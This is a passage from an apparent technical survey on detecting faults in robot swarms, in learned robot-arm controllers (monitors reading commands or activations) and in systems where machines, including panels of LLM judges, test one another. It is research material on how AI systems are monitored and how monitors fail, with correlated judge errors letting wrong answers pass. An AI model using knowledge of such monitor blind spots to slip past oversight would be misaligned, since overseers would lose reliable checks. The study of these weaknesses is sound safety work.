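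Millard and colleagues found the same trade-off with the real robot. They slowed its left wheel and compared 15 runs with 15 healthy ones from the same starting position. The faulty robot was distinguishable in every run after seven seconds, but after about nine seconds the healthy robot turned away from the wall and the two paths crossed. In a longer test with averaged residuals, five-second predictions were better than chance but often too short to reveal the fault. Ten-second predictions were almost perfect, and the 57-millimetre threshold gave the highest detection rate possible without false alarms. Fifteen-second predictions were much worse because the simulation had drifted too far from reality. These results cover one fault in one robot, and they warn that other faults may require a different prediction period.

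The method is harder to use in a swarm, because a neighbour may be reacting to robots that the observer can't sense. Millard's thesis moved on to simulated swarms and to analysing recent behaviour instead of predicting what comes next. According to Tarapore and colleagues, nobody had demonstrated the approach on a swarm of real robots by 2017. They also object that it requires detailed knowledge of correct behaviour in advance, and so doesn't suit robots that adapt their behaviour.

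Faults that come and go are a problem for any method that averages over time. Oğuz, Garone and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive—reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms*, say they know of no earlier swarm method that focuses on such faults. Their method compares messages rather than watching movement. They simulated 20 robots in formation behind a moving leader, with position data passing down from robot to robot. Each follower sets up backup routes to the leader before any fault occurs, then tests whether recent data from its usual route differ statistically from the data on each backup route. If enough of these comparisons indicate a fault, normally at least half, the follower switches to one of the backups. It switches back once the difference has settled.

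Oğuz and colleagues report high accuracy and few false alarms, but the test assumes that the backup data are correct and that the leader has no faults. If the leader sent a wrong position, every route would presumably carry the same error. The method also detects only faults that corrupt the data, so a follower whose wheel occasionally slips could go undetected if its position reports stayed accurate.

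### Matching a new fault to faults already resolved

An alarm from the simulated copy shows that a robot is behaving wrongly, but not which part has failed. Millard and colleagues considered also simulating each type of fault, but somebody would have to know every way the robot could fail. O'Keeffe and colleagues instead let the swarm build a record of faults as it encountered them. They tested the idea on simulated marXbots, two-wheeled robots 17 centimetres across.

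Like Tarapore and colleagues, they describe a robot's behaviour with six yes-or-no answers: whether it has a neighbour within about a metre, whether it has one within about 30 centimetres, whether it is moving at more than 80 per cent of full speed, whether it is moving at more than 20 per cent, whether it is turning quickly, and whether its software has frozen. But they collect two sets of answers, one from the watched robot, based on its own sensors and motor commands, and one from a neighbour observing it from outside.

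The two sets of answers should agree if the robot is working properly. If a motor has failed, the robot may report that it is driving at full speed while its neighbour sees it standing still. The neighbour declares a fault when the answers disagree in at least 88 per cent of 29 successive readings, and stores those readings as the fault's signature.

The neighbour then calculates how closely the signature correlates with each one in its memory, which holds up to 18. Identical signatures have a correlation of 1. If the best match is above 0.56, the neighbour assumes that the fault is the same as in the matching case and starts the repair that worked then. If the two sets of answers agree again afterwards, it considers the fault resolved, stores the new signature with its diagnosis and passes both on to other robots.

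O'Keeffe and colleagues ran this experiment 100 times for each of four swarm sizes, from 10 to 160 robots. The swarms correctly diagnosed 68 to 76 per cent of faults from memory, and 3 to 5 per cent of the attempts failed. Detecting a fault took 44 to 59 seconds on average. A swarm of ten that started with another swarm's memory diagnosed 93 per cent of its faults from memory, even though the other swarm had worked in an arena without obstacles. The experiment did not measure a false-alarm rate. The repairs, such as replacing a motor, were also simulated, because the researchers knew of no swarm robot that could perform them.

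O'Keeffe's 2024 method for gradual wear combines this kind of memory with a comparison to the group. Each robot scores five-second samples of its speed, turning and power use. The score rises when the robot keeps repeating the same pattern, and rises faster if the pattern resembles a known fault. It falls when the robot's neighbours show the same pattern. When the score passes a threshold, the robot returns to base for repair. The memory of known faults should help when a few neighbours have the same problem, but a fault that most of them share would still lower the score.

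In simulations with up to 20 TurtleBot3 robots, swarms using the method averaged between 70 and 97 per cent of their performance in perfect conditions. In most of the cases tested, no robot broke down away from the base. The method mostly uses data that each robot records about itself and sends to the others, so an observer that could only watch its neighbours could not use it.

### Ordering a diagnostic movement

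Matching signatures doesn't work if two faults produce the same movement. O'Keeffe and colleagues give the example of a robot standing motionless against a wall. Its sensors may have failed, so that it drove into the wall and got stuck, or its motors may have died while it was there by chance. As with the valve that might be jammed, the observer needs an input that a robot with failed sensors would respond to differently from one with dead motors.

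The neighbour therefore approaches the faulty robot and gives it a series of orders. It does this when a type of fault first appears and has no match in memory. The table lists the six tests in sequence.

| Order to the faulty robot | Result that reveals a fault | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | It doesn't respond and keeps moving | Frozen software |
| Stop | It doesn't respond and is standing still | Power failure |
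| Report any robot in range | It reports none, with the tester beside it | Complete sensor failure |
| Spin on each wheel in turn | It fails to make one or both turns | Complete motor failure |
| Drive straight ahead | It moves in a curve | Partial motor failure |
| Turn in a full circle while reporting the tester | It loses the tester for part of the circle | Partial sensor failure |

The robot at the wall is now easy to diagnose. If its sensors have failed, it won't report the tester beside it. If a motor has failed, it will report the tester but won't spin. The tests for the most severe faults come first because these faults would spoil the later tests. For example, a robot without power would also fail to spin, and the tester might conclude that it needed a new motor.

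In 2008, Kutzer and colleagues used diagnostic manoeuvres for groups of robots and interpreted the results with a trained statistical model. The tests by O'Keeffe and colleagues require no training, but somebody has to write one for every type of fault. If a robot passes all six tests, the tester treats the alarm as false and lets the robot return to work, so a seventh type of fault could go undetected. Two simultaneous faults might also mislead the tester, but the experiments covered only one fault at a time in each robot.

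Tests take time and space. During a test, neither robot can do its normal work, and the tester warns other robots to stay away. In the swarm of 160, a faulty robot was sometimes surrounded by robots that couldn't move aside, which O'Keeffe and colleagues think disrupted some tests. Spinning on one wheel is harmless for a small robot in an empty arena but could be dangerous for a warehouse vehicle carrying a heavy load.

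The tests also depend on communication. A robot whose only fault is a broken radio would not receive the order to stop, so it would keep moving. The tester would then diagnose frozen software and restart the robot, which would not fix the radio.

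## Monitoring a learned robot controller from its commands or its activations

Comparing a robot with a simulated copy of its program does not reveal faults in the program. If a robot arm's controller misjudges where a bowl is, a perfect copy will misjudge it too, so the two will agree even as the gripper misses the bowl.

Many newer robot arms have this problem because their controllers are vision-language-action models, which are large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movement commands. Engineers train these networks on recorded demonstrations, so nobody has written down what the controller should do at each moment.

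Most of these controllers output several actions at a time. LingBot-VLA, for example, outputs fifty, but the robot carries out only ten before the controller observes the scene again and replaces the other forty with a new plan. OpenVLA, by contrast, outputs one action at a time.

A monitor connected to the controller can read all these commands, including the planned actions that the robot never carries out. A monitor with white-box access can also read the controller's activations. Several research groups have recently built detectors of both kinds, so we can ask how much the extra access helps.

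### Two signals in the commands

In *ActProbe*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a failure detector that uses only the controller's commands and the wording of the task. They noticed that a controller heading for failure tends to keep revising its plans and to command oversized corrections, and their detector measures each tendency with one number.

The temporal consistency error (TCE) measures revision. Each plan contains H actions, the robot carries out s of them before the next plan, and each action consists of D numbers. Two successive plans therefore overlap for m = H − s steps. Write p₁ to pₘ for the earlier plan's actions at those steps and q₁ to qₘ for the new plan's. Then

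$$\mathrm{TCE} = \frac{1}{mD} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \| p_k - q_k \|^2 .$$

In words, the detector takes each moment that both plans cover, squares the difference between the two planned actions, and averages. The second signal, the action chunk magnitude (ACM), is the overall size of all H actions in the new plan:

$$\mathrm{ACM} = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{H} \| q_k \|^2} .$$

Suppose a gripper moves along a single line. Each plan has four movements, in centimetres, and the arm carries out two before replanning. The table shows two ways the gripper could end up reversing direction.

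| | First plan | Next plan | Movement carried out | TCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller revises its plan | 2, 2, 2, 1 | −1, −2, −2, −1 | 2, 2, −1, −2 | 9 |
| Controller planned the reversal | 2, 2, −1, −2 | −1, −2, −2, −1 | 2, 2, −1, −2 | 0 |

In the first row, the plans overlap on two movements, which are 2 and 1 in the first plan and −1 and −2 in the next. Both differences are 3, so the error is (9 + 9) / 2 = 9. In the second row, the plans agree, so the error is zero. The magnitude is √10, or about 3.2, in both rows.

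In both cases, a robot watching from across the room sees the gripper move forward four centimetres and back three. It cannot tell the cases apart because the evidence that would distinguish them is two movements in the first plan that the arm never made.

### Turning the signals into an alarm

A small neural network converts the signals into a probability of failure each time the controller makes a new plan. It has about 24,000 parameters, whereas OpenVLA has seven billion. It also receives the fraction of the time limit that has elapsed, and it keeps a running memory, so it can respond to a slow drift as well as a sudden jump. Huang and colleagues train it on up to 50 attempts per task, including both successes and failures.

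Huang and colleagues set the alarm threshold using only successful attempts. They run the detector on successful attempts that it was not trained on, record the highest score in each, and sort these scores from lowest to highest. With n attempts and a target false-alarm rate of α, the threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For 19 attempts and a target of 15 per cent, this is position 20 × 0.85 = 17. The highest score from a new successful attempt is equally likely to fall into any of the 20 places in the ranking, and only the top three are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 3 in 20.

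This guarantee holds only if new attempts come from the same conditions as the old ones, and it doesn't cover how many failures the detector will catch. A false-alarm rate of 15 per cent is also high for an arm that usually works. If 90 of 100 attempts succeed, the detector could raise false alarms on 13 or 14 of them.

### How early the commands give a failure away

Huang and colleagues compared ActProbe with other detectors on four controllers doing simulated household and table-top tasks. Each detector received only the first quarter of an attempt. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen failure a higher score than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. The table compares ActProbe with the best activation-based detector in each case.

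| Controller and task set | Trained tasks: ActProbe | Trained tasks: best with activations | New tasks: ActProbe | New tasks: best with activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, LIBERO | 0.801 | 0.796 | 0.714 | 0.628 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.763 | 0.809 | 0.738 | 0.679 |
| GR00T, RoboCasa | 0.774 | 0.742 | 0.763 | 0.703 |
| π0.5, RoboCasa, single-stage | 0.700 | 0.749 | 0.738 | 0.731 |
| π0.5, RoboCasa, multi-stage | 0.827 | 0.809 | not tested | not tested |

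On tasks the detectors had trained on, ActProbe is ahead in three rows and clearly behind in two. On new tasks it is ahead in all four rows, and Huang and colleagues report an average lead of 0.09 over SAFE-MLP, the strongest single rival. The lead is about 0.05 against the best activation-based detector in each row, which is a harder comparison.

Their explanation is that activations mix the look of the scene with what the controller is doing. A detector trained on them may learn to recognize failure in one kitchen but not in another. Commands contain much less information about the scene. They also mean similar things across controllers. For example, a version of ActProbe trained on GR00T scored between 0.58 and 0.70 on π0.5 without retraining.

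The OpenVLA row is the most relevant to an observer across the room. OpenVLA plans only one action at a time, so its successive plans don't overlap, and the consistency error becomes the squared difference between one action and the next. The score of 0.738 therefore doesn't depend on unexecuted plans. The observer could try to estimate the same differences from the arm's movement, but its measurements would be noisier, and a slipping motor would distort them.

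One reason to be cautious about these scores is that failed attempts often run until the time limit. A quarter of a failed attempt can therefore last longer than a quarter of a successful one, and a detector with access to the elapsed time might score higher because of this difference.

The physical test is more worrying. Huang and colleagues recorded 24 attempts by a two-armed humanoid robot to pick up a pear or a milk carton, and counted a detector as right if it raised an alarm on a failure or stayed silent on a success. ActProbe was right 11 times, SAFE-MLP five times and a third detector once. A monitor that always raised an alarm and one that never did would be right 24 times between them, so one of the two would have been right at least 12 times, more often than ActProbe. The detector and its threshold both came from a simulated arm of a different design, so the condition for the false-alarm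 guarantee was not met.

ActProbe may be more useful where a false alarm does little harm. Huang and colleagues used a continually retrained version to stop attempts that seemed likely to fail while a controller was learning by trial and error. The controller reached the usual success rate with 2.9 times fewer interactions with the simulator.

### What detectors gain from activations

SAFE (Qiao Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the standard activation-based detector in these comparisons. It trains a small network on a controller's activations during successful and failed attempts. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) criticises SAFE for labelling every step of a failed attempt as a failure. If an arm grasps a carrot correctly and then drops it beside the bowl, the detector learns to treat the correct grasp as a sign of failure.

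Park and colleagues also read activations, but they train their detector without anyone marking when each failure began. The training pushes the highest suspicion score in a failed attempt above the highest in a successful one. It also pushes the average score after the sharpest rise above the average before it.

On a physical arm handling cubes, SAFE-MLP had a balanced accuracy of 0.992 on trained tasks and 0.797 on new ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. The new detector scored 0.966 on trained tasks and 0.914 on new ones, and it reached 0.972 on new kitchen tasks. These results suggest that activation-based detectors don't always generalise badly. In simulation, Park and colleagues gained about 19 percentage points over uniform labels with the same activations, so a poor result for one activation-based detector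 may be due to its training.

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, use no failure data. They fit a probe, a weighted sum of the activations, on successful attempts to predict what fraction of the task remains. If a task normally takes 200 steps, a quarter of it should remain at step 150. If the probe predicts 0.6 instead, the attempt is 0.35 behind schedule, and the monitor raises an alarm if that gap exceeds its threshold.

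In their comparison, the activation probe outperformed the command-based detectors. On new simulated tasks, the probe scored an AUROC of 0.900 when judging whole attempts, compared with 0.843 for the best command-based detector and 0.667 for the best camera-based one. On new tasks with a physical arm, the probe averaged 0.81 when judging single moments, and the best command-based detector averaged 0.59. However, Bhardwaj and colleagues did not test ActProbe, which learns from failures, and the command-based detectors they tested had no failures to learn from. The best of these detectors also has to query the controller for several alternative plans at each moment, as well as read its commands.

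Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) found in *VLA-FAIL*, using six physical tasks, that commands and activations partly reveal different failures. Their system runs two detectors and raises an alarm if either one does. One compares overlapping plans, much as ActProbe does, but divides the disagreement by the arm's speed, because a one-centimetre error matters more in slow, precise work. The other measures how far the activations are from those that the controller's training data produced.

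The command-based detector did well when the arm made jerky movements. The activation-based detector tended to do better when the arm repeated a futile attempt or defaulted to a stock movement that did not fit the scene. The commands for a smooth, consistent movement show little sign of error even when the movement is wrong.

Combining the detectors made the results steadier but not always better. Seligmann and colleagues scored them by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1.0 is perfect. For π0.5 in a kitchen task, the command detector scored 0.99 and the activation detector 0.62. The combination scored only 0.74 because the activation detector added false alarms.

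Monitoring either the commands or the activations can miss a failure that is confident and consistent. If someone asks for the blue spoon and the arm smoothly picks up the brown one, the plans are consistent with each other and the activations may look familiar, even though an onlooker who knows the instruction can see the error at once.

These studies don't settle whether commands or activations are better for detection, because they use different tasks, measures and training data. But they show that a monitor without activations can compete with one that uses them. Over whole attempts, ActProbe scored between 0.88 and 0.99 on new tasks, although part of that may come from failed attempts lasting longer.

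### Separating an activation into named features

A detector that gives a single score raises an alarm without showing what went wrong. Ahmed and colleagues developed MIND, which uses activations to raise an alarm and give reasons for it. MIND begins with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few "features". Each feature is a direction in the space of activations, and its strength is zero most of the time.

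Suppose a layer has only two numbers and its dictionary has three features. "Gripper near the bowl" adds (1, 0) to the activation, "gripper closing next" adds (0, 1), and "arm moving down next" adds (0.6, 0.8). An activation of (1.2, 1.6) could then mean either that the first two features are on, with strengths of 1.2 and 1.6, or that only the third is on, with a strength of 2, since both combinations reproduce it exactly.

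The autoencoder chooses between them by a preference for economy. During training it minimises

$$\left\| x - \hat{x} \right\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i \alpha_i ,$$

where x is the activation, x̂ is the reconstruction, the αs are the strengths and λ sets the price of using them. The first combination has a total strength of 2.8 and the second a total of 2, so the autoencoder prefers "arm moving down next". This is a sensible bet if the controller registers only a few things at a time, but it is still a bet. In OpenVLA each activation has 4,096 numbers and the dictionary has 16,384 features, of which about 50 are on at once.

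The features come without names, so Ahmed and colleagues wrote a list of concepts in advance, covering states such as "bowl grasped" and decisions such as "gripper closing next". The simulator's records show when each state is true. A feature is given a concept's name if the concept is true at least 90 per cent of the times the feature is on, and the feature is on at least 5 per cent of the times the concept is true. It must then meet both thresholds again on attempts not used to choose the name. No single raw number in OpenVLA's activations passed this test, and neither did any feature from an untrained copy of the network.

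A name assigned this way shows that the feature occurs with the concept. To test whether such features affect the controller's actions, Ahmed and colleagues held individual features at 1.5 times their highest recorded strength while OpenVLA ran. For 12 of 14 movement features, the share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 0.25 to at least 0.92. Shifting the activations by the same amount in random directions had almost no effect.

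In the same test on π0.5, keeping the feature for moving in one direction switched on reduced movement in that direction from 36 per cent of steps to 6 per cent. Ahmed and colleagues found the same reversal with directions in the activations that they had fitted to labelled data, so they attribute it to how π0.5 encodes its decisions. The feature's name still predicts what the arm will do next, but somebody who strengthened the feature to correct the arm would make it less likely to move as intended.

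### Dividing an alarm among the features

For each named feature, the monitor records whether it is on, how much of the time it has been on over three recent periods, and how often it has been switching on and off. Ahmed and colleagues call these values z and give each a weight w, learned from successful and failed attempts. The failure score s is the weighted sum. Its distance from the score of an average successful moment divides exactly into one part per value:

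$$s - \bar{s} = \sum_j w_j \,(z_j - \bar{z}_j).$$

Suppose "gripper closing next" has a weight of 3 and has been on for 60 per cent of recent frames, compared with the usual 10 per cent. It adds 3 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 1.5 to the score. "Bowl grasped" has a weight of −1 and is usually on for 40 per cent of frames, but is now off, so it adds −1 × (0 − 0.4) = 0.4. If nothing else has changed, the score is 1.9 above average, and "gripper closing next" accounts for about four-fifths of the increase.

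One real alarm, on an OpenVLA attempt to pick up a black bowl, came 32 steps after the failure began. The decision to close the gripper made up 30 per cent of the evidence and a forward movement 13 per cent. The largest part, 32 per cent, was the inactivity of features that are active in every ordinary frame. An engineer can learn from this that something unusual was happening, but little about what it was.

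For π0.5 in simulation, monitors detected failures about equally well from named features (AUROC 0.991) and from unprocessed activations (0.988). With 77 failures and 88 successes, the difference is too small to be meaningful. Using named features halved the false alarms, from 6 to 3 per cent of successful attempts, and the alarm typically came 10 steps after the failure began instead of 25. However, the score of 0.991, the best published detection figure, came from a monitor built on decision trees. The exact division into parts, which gives the cleanest explanation, applies only to the version that uses a weighted sum.

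On a physical arm putting a pot and its lid on a stove, the best of several monitors that the team had specified beforehand scored 0.84. With only 11 failures and 8 successes, the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.64 to 1.00. The main version scored 0.70 and the one using unprocessed activations scored 0.74, both with intervals that include chance.

Ahmed and colleagues attribute the drop to the short recordings. Because the operator stopped failing attempts early, only 9 to 14 per cent of their frames showed the failure, compared with about 65 per cent for OpenVLA in simulation. A shortage of attempts does not explain the drop, because the median score stayed at 0.86 or above when they cut the simulated data to the same number of attempts.

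### Choosing between causes

In the bowl example, a monitor that reads commands can rule out a slipping motor, but it may not be able to tell whether the robot misjudged the position or closed too early, since both may produce the same command. Repeating the attempt from another side or at another speed could distinguish the two, but a monitor that has to explain a single attempt while it is happening can't do that.

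MIND offers a way to distinguish an early decision to close the gripper from an error in locating the bowl. If the feature for closing is on while the feature for "gripper near the bowl" is off, MIND reports an early decision. If the controller had wrongly placed the bowl within reach, the second feature should also have been on.

This reasoning depends on what an inactive feature indicates. A feature can be named after a concept even if it is active as little as 5 per cent of the time that concept is true. Several features may share a concept and together cover more of it, but inactivity is still much weaker evidence than activity. The test that held features on is also of limited help here, because all 14 OpenVLA features it used concerned moving or turning the arm, and none concerned the gripper.

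The checks on the explanations mostly concern consistency. When Ahmed and colleagues refitted the monitor on resampled data, the leading concept in an alarm usually stayed among the top three. The language model's answers about OpenVLA attempts matched the record of features it had received 85 to 89 per cent of the time. A note can match that record and still be wrong about the failure, and the notes often were. For OpenVLA, they gave the correct failure type in 15 of 48 cases, ranging from 2 of 19 in one set of tasks to 9 of 14 in another. For π0.5 in simulation, the notes were right about a third of the failures the monitor had detected.

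On the stove task, the notes gave the correct failure in 3 of 8 cases. The main mistake was confusing failures to grasp the lid with failures to put it in place after grasping it. Features for holding the lid had activated briefly in attempts where the hand never held it. A camera can often show whether the hand grasped the lid, though in three further failures the hand blocked the view. It would make sense to use the camera to determine what happened to the lid, and the activations to determine what the controller registered.

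Even a correct failure type would not identify the cause. The simulator can confirm that the arm never grasped the bowl, but it doesn't record whether the controller misjudged a distance or closed the gripper too soon. Researchers could test for the cause directly by planting known faults. For example, they could train one controller on demonstrations in which the gripper closes early and another on demonstrations in which the bowl's position is shifted, then check whether MIND can tell the two apart. They could also suppress the closing feature during a failing attempt and check whether the arm goes on to reach the bowl. Ahmed and colleagues altered features only to check that the controller's actions depend on them, not to correct a failing attempt.

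Activations would explain only what the controller computed, and an engineer may also want to know why it learned to compute that. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) traces a controller's successes and failures to the training demonstrations that influenced them most. If a few demonstrations taught the arm to close early, the engineer can remove them and retrain the controller, but this requires access to the training data.

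## Letting machines test one another when the testers may be faulty

The methods described so far assume that the observer works. But a swarm robot with a broken range sensor may report healthy neighbours as faulty, and a monitor watching a robot arm can break down too. When machines check each other, somebody has to decide which reports to believe without knowing which machines are faulty.

*On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems* (Preparata, Metze and Chien, 1967) studies this problem for computers with several units. Each unit tests some of the others and reports each one as healthy or faulty. A healthy tester always reports correctly, while a faulty tester may report anything, including the truth. The complete set of reports is called the syndrome. According to *A Distributed System-level Diagnosis Model for the Implementation of Unreliable Failure Detectors* (Duarte,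 Rodrigues and colleagues, 2022), in the original model a central computer outside the system collects the syndrome and works out which units are faulty. It does not need to read any unit's internal state.

### Finding the faults that fit the reports

Suppose units A, B and C all test one another. A reports that B and C are faulty. B and C both report that A is faulty, and each reports that the other is healthy. The central computer can check each possible list of faulty units against these reports. For each list, it needs to check only the reports from units not on the list, because those units would be healthy and their reports would have to be correct.

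| Faulty units | Does the list fit? |
|---|---|
| A | Yes. B and C correctly accuse A and clear each other |
| B and C | Yes. A correctly accuses both |
| B | No. A would be healthy but accuses C, which would also be healthy |
| A and B | No. C would be healthy but clears B |
| A, B and C | Yes. No healthy unit is left to contradict it |

The last row shows a general problem. *Hybrid Fault diagnosis capability analysis of Hypercubes under the PMC model* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2017) points out that any syndrome is consistent with every unit being faulty, so investigators usually assume an upper limit, t, on the number of faults. If at most one of the three units can be faulty, it must be A. If two can be, the reports fit either a fault in A alone or faults in both B and C.

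A system is t-diagnosable if its syndrome identifies exactly which units are faulty whenever there are at most t faulty units. This requires at least 2t + 1 units, and each unit must have at least t testers. With only 2t units, t faulty ones could clear each other and accuse the rest, and the healthy half would do the same, so the syndrome would not show which half was faulty. If a unit had fewer than t testers, they could all be faulty, leaving no reliable report on whether that unit was faulty too.

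*Characterization of Connection Assignment of Diagnosable Systems* (Hakimi and Amin, 1974) proved that these two conditions are enough if no two units test each other. Otherwise they may not be enough. In a system of five, for example, two units might test each other and share their only other tester. Each then has two testers, as the conditions for t = 2 require. But if the shared tester is faulty and the two units accuse each other, the reports don't show which of them is right.

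A more general condition also covers this case. Liu, Hu and Gao (2018), in *The g-good neighbor conditional diagnosability of locally exchanged twisted cubes*, credit it to Dahbura and Masson. It requires that, for any two different lists of up to t faulty units, some unit on neither list tests a unit that is on only one of them. That tester is healthy whichever list is correct, so its report rules one of them out. If every unit tests every other, 2t + 1 units are always enough, because two lists of up to t units leave at least one unit on neither.

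### A five-unit case

Five units stand in a circle, and each tests the next two. At most two are faulty. No two units test each other, so Hakimi and Amin's result guarantees that the central computer can find the faults. It receives these reports:

| Tester | Accuses | Clears |
|---|---|---|
| A | C | B |
| B | C and D | nobody |
| C | nobody | D and E |
| D | A | E |
| E | A and B | nobody |

Counting accusations would give the wrong answer. A and C have two each, B and D have one each, and E has none, so an investigator who went by the count would replace A and C.

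Starting with E works better. If E were faulty, C and D would be faulty too, because both cleared it. That would make three faults, which is over the limit of two, so E is healthy. E's reports are therefore correct, so A and B are faulty. Those are the only two faults allowed, so C and D are healthy.

This answer depends on the maximum number of units that could be faulty. If three could be, the reports would also fit C, D and E being the faulty ones, because A and B would then be right in everything they reported. If each unit tested only its next neighbour, the circle would need five tests instead of ten, but with only one tester per unit, the system could handle only one fault.

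In a large network, the number of faults that can be diagnosed usually depends more on how many testers each unit has than on how many units there are. *Diagnosabilities of Regular Networks* (Chang, Chang and Chen, 2004) lists results for hypercubes, a common way of wiring processors together. In a hypercube of 1,024 processors, each processor has ten neighbours that can test it, so the system is only 10-diagnosable, although the 2t + 1 condition alone would allow 511 faults. The guarantee rises to 18 faults if engineers accept that they may replace some healthy processors along with the faulty ones.

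The limit of ten allows for the worst case, in which all of a processor's neighbours fail together. Liu and colleagues consider this very unlikely in a large system. They cite a formula under which the same hypercube can handle 63 faults, provided every healthy processor has at least three healthy neighbours. This assumption is reasonable if faults occur at random, but not if one bad software update reaches a whole group of neighbours at once.

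### Giving two machines the same job

A tester may not know the right answer to the job it sets. The comparison model, which Chang and colleagues trace to Malek, avoids this problem by sending the same job to two units and comparing their outputs. If the outputs match, the comparing unit reports that both are healthy. If they differ, at least one is faulty. If the comparing unit is itself faulty, its report is unreliable. Wang, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The g-good-neighbor diagnosability of product networks under the PMC model*, add that comparison needs no extra hardware and can detect both temporary and permanent faults.

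This suits software agents that are closed to each other. A planning agent could ask three route agents for the length of the shortest toll-free drive to the airport. If two answer 60 kilometres and the third answers 66, the planner concludes that the third is faulty, without needing a map or access to any agent's internal state. The planner asks for the length rather than the route because the question must have only one right answer, and two healthy agents might suggest different routes of the same length.

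The model assumes that a faulty unit's output never matches the output of the unit beside it. This is plausible for random hardware faults, which rarely produce the same wrong number in two units. But if two of the route agents rely on the same outdated list of toll roads, both may answer 60 kilometres when the true figure is 66. The planner would then clear both of them and blame the agent that answered correctly.

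### Judging a machine by its silence

Some testers only check whether a machine is still running. Usually, each machine sends the others a short message, or heartbeat, at regular intervals, and a program called a failure detector flags any machine that stays silent for too long as possibly failed. Like the flashing lights in a robot swarm, this method detects only complete failures, so it would never flag a language model that answers on time but wrongly.

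A slow machine can look like a crashed one. Suppose each machine sends a heartbeat every second, and the detector reports a crash after three seconds of silence. At noon, one machine crashes and a congested network starts delaying another's messages by five seconds. Three seconds later, the detector has heard from neither machine and can't tell which one crashed. Allowing ten seconds of silence would avoid this false alarm but delay the detection of every real crash. If there is no limit on how long a message can take, the detector can never be certain that a silent machine has crashed, however long it waits.

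As Duarte and colleagues describe, a 1985 theorem showed that when delays have no limit and machines may crash, no method can guarantee that the machines will agree on a common decision. In the 1990s, Chandra and Toueg showed that a detector can help even if it makes mistakes. Agreement becomes possible if healthy machines eventually suspect every crashed machine and if, after some point, at least one healthy machine is never suspected. The others can then use that machine as a leader.

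Heartbeats also take up network capacity. If each of 1,000 machines sends one to all the others, they send about a million messages per interval. A method from 1992 arranges the tests in a ring and needs at most one test per machine in each round, but news of a failure may take up to 1,000 rounds to reach every machine. The method doesn't need the central computer, because each healthy machine gathers the test results and makes its own diagnosis.

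### When a healthy tester misses a fault

Preparata and colleagues assumed that a healthy tester detects every fault in the units it tests. A black-box test can't guarantee this, as the combination lock example showed.

If a test misses a fault, a healthy machine can be blamed. Suppose A tests B, B tests C, and C tests A, and only B is faulty. A's test misses the fault and clears B. B then wrongly accuses C, and C correctly clears A. If the central computer assumes that there is only one fault and that healthy machines' tests are always right, these results fit only a fault in C. It would replace C and leave B running.

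Extra tests can sometimes expose the mistake. In the five-unit case, suppose D had missed A's fault and cleared it. E would still have to be healthy and A and B faulty, but clearing A would now make D look faulty too. That would make three apparent faults, so no list of two would fit the reports. The central computer couldn't identify the wrong report, but it could detect that one of its assumptions had failed.

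If every tester misses the same kind of fault, however, all of them will clear a machine that has it, and adding testers of the same kind won't help. Duarte and colleagues mention later models in which healthy testers can make mistakes, but an overseer still needs some estimate of how often those mistakes occur and how independent they are.

### Counting the faults among AI judges

The limit on the number of faults usually rests on the assumption that faults are rare and independent. If each of five machines has a 10 per cent chance of being faulty and the faults are independent, the chance that three or more are faulty is about 0.9 per cent. If all five run the same software and its defects cause every fault, they fail together, and the chance that three or more are faulty rises to 10 per cent.

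Developers now often use language models to judge the answers of other models, sometimes in panels that vote. We can apply the fault limit to such a panel by counting a judge as faulty on any question it gets wrong. A panel of nine can then tolerate at most four faulty judges, because 2 × 4 + 1 = 9.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine language models from seven families (groups of related models from one developer). The models judged whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs. If their mistakes were independent, we would expect all nine to be wrong on fewer than one pair.

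Kohli converts the overlap into a number of independent votes. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the formula is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\varphi}.$$

Nine judges count as nine votes if their errors are independent (φ = 0) and as one vote if they always fail on the same questions (φ = 1). The measured correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges count as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would count as less than 2.6 votes.

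This figure can't simply replace n in the 2t + 1 condition, because it describes average overlap and the condition covers the worst case. A more direct check is to count how often too many judges fail at once. When a panel votes for a wrong answer, fewer than half of its judges can have been right, so the number of faulty judges must have exceeded the limit. The table applies this check to Kohli's panel and to 15 models that answered legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026).

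| Panel and task | Most faults the panel can tolerate | Vote was wrong | Expected with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 judges, pairs of sentences | 4 | 28% | 6% |
| 9 judges, choosing the better of two answers | 4 | 7.3% | 0.5% |
| 15 models, Colombian law | 7 | 15.7% | not estimated |

The first row probably overstates the problem. Kohli counted a judge as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 people, and many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous. At least 80 per cent of the people agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 pairs. Even on those pairs, the nine judges were worth only 2.7 votes. The second row uses questions with fixed right answers, and the limit of four was exceeded about 15 times as often as it would be if errors were independent.

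Answer keys can be wrong as well. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions in a large test that all of the 37 models it tested got wrong. On seven of those questions, at least 36 models chose the same wrong answer, which the paper attributes to flaws in the test.

Shared errors do even more damage to the comparison model, which assumes that faulty units give different outputs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, whereas random choice among the wrong options would give 33 per cent. On the Colombian questions, the figure for models that failed was 87 per cent. In Kohli's test, all nine judges gave the same answer to 319 pairs. That answer was wrong for 29 of them,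 and a comparison would have cleared all nine judges each time.

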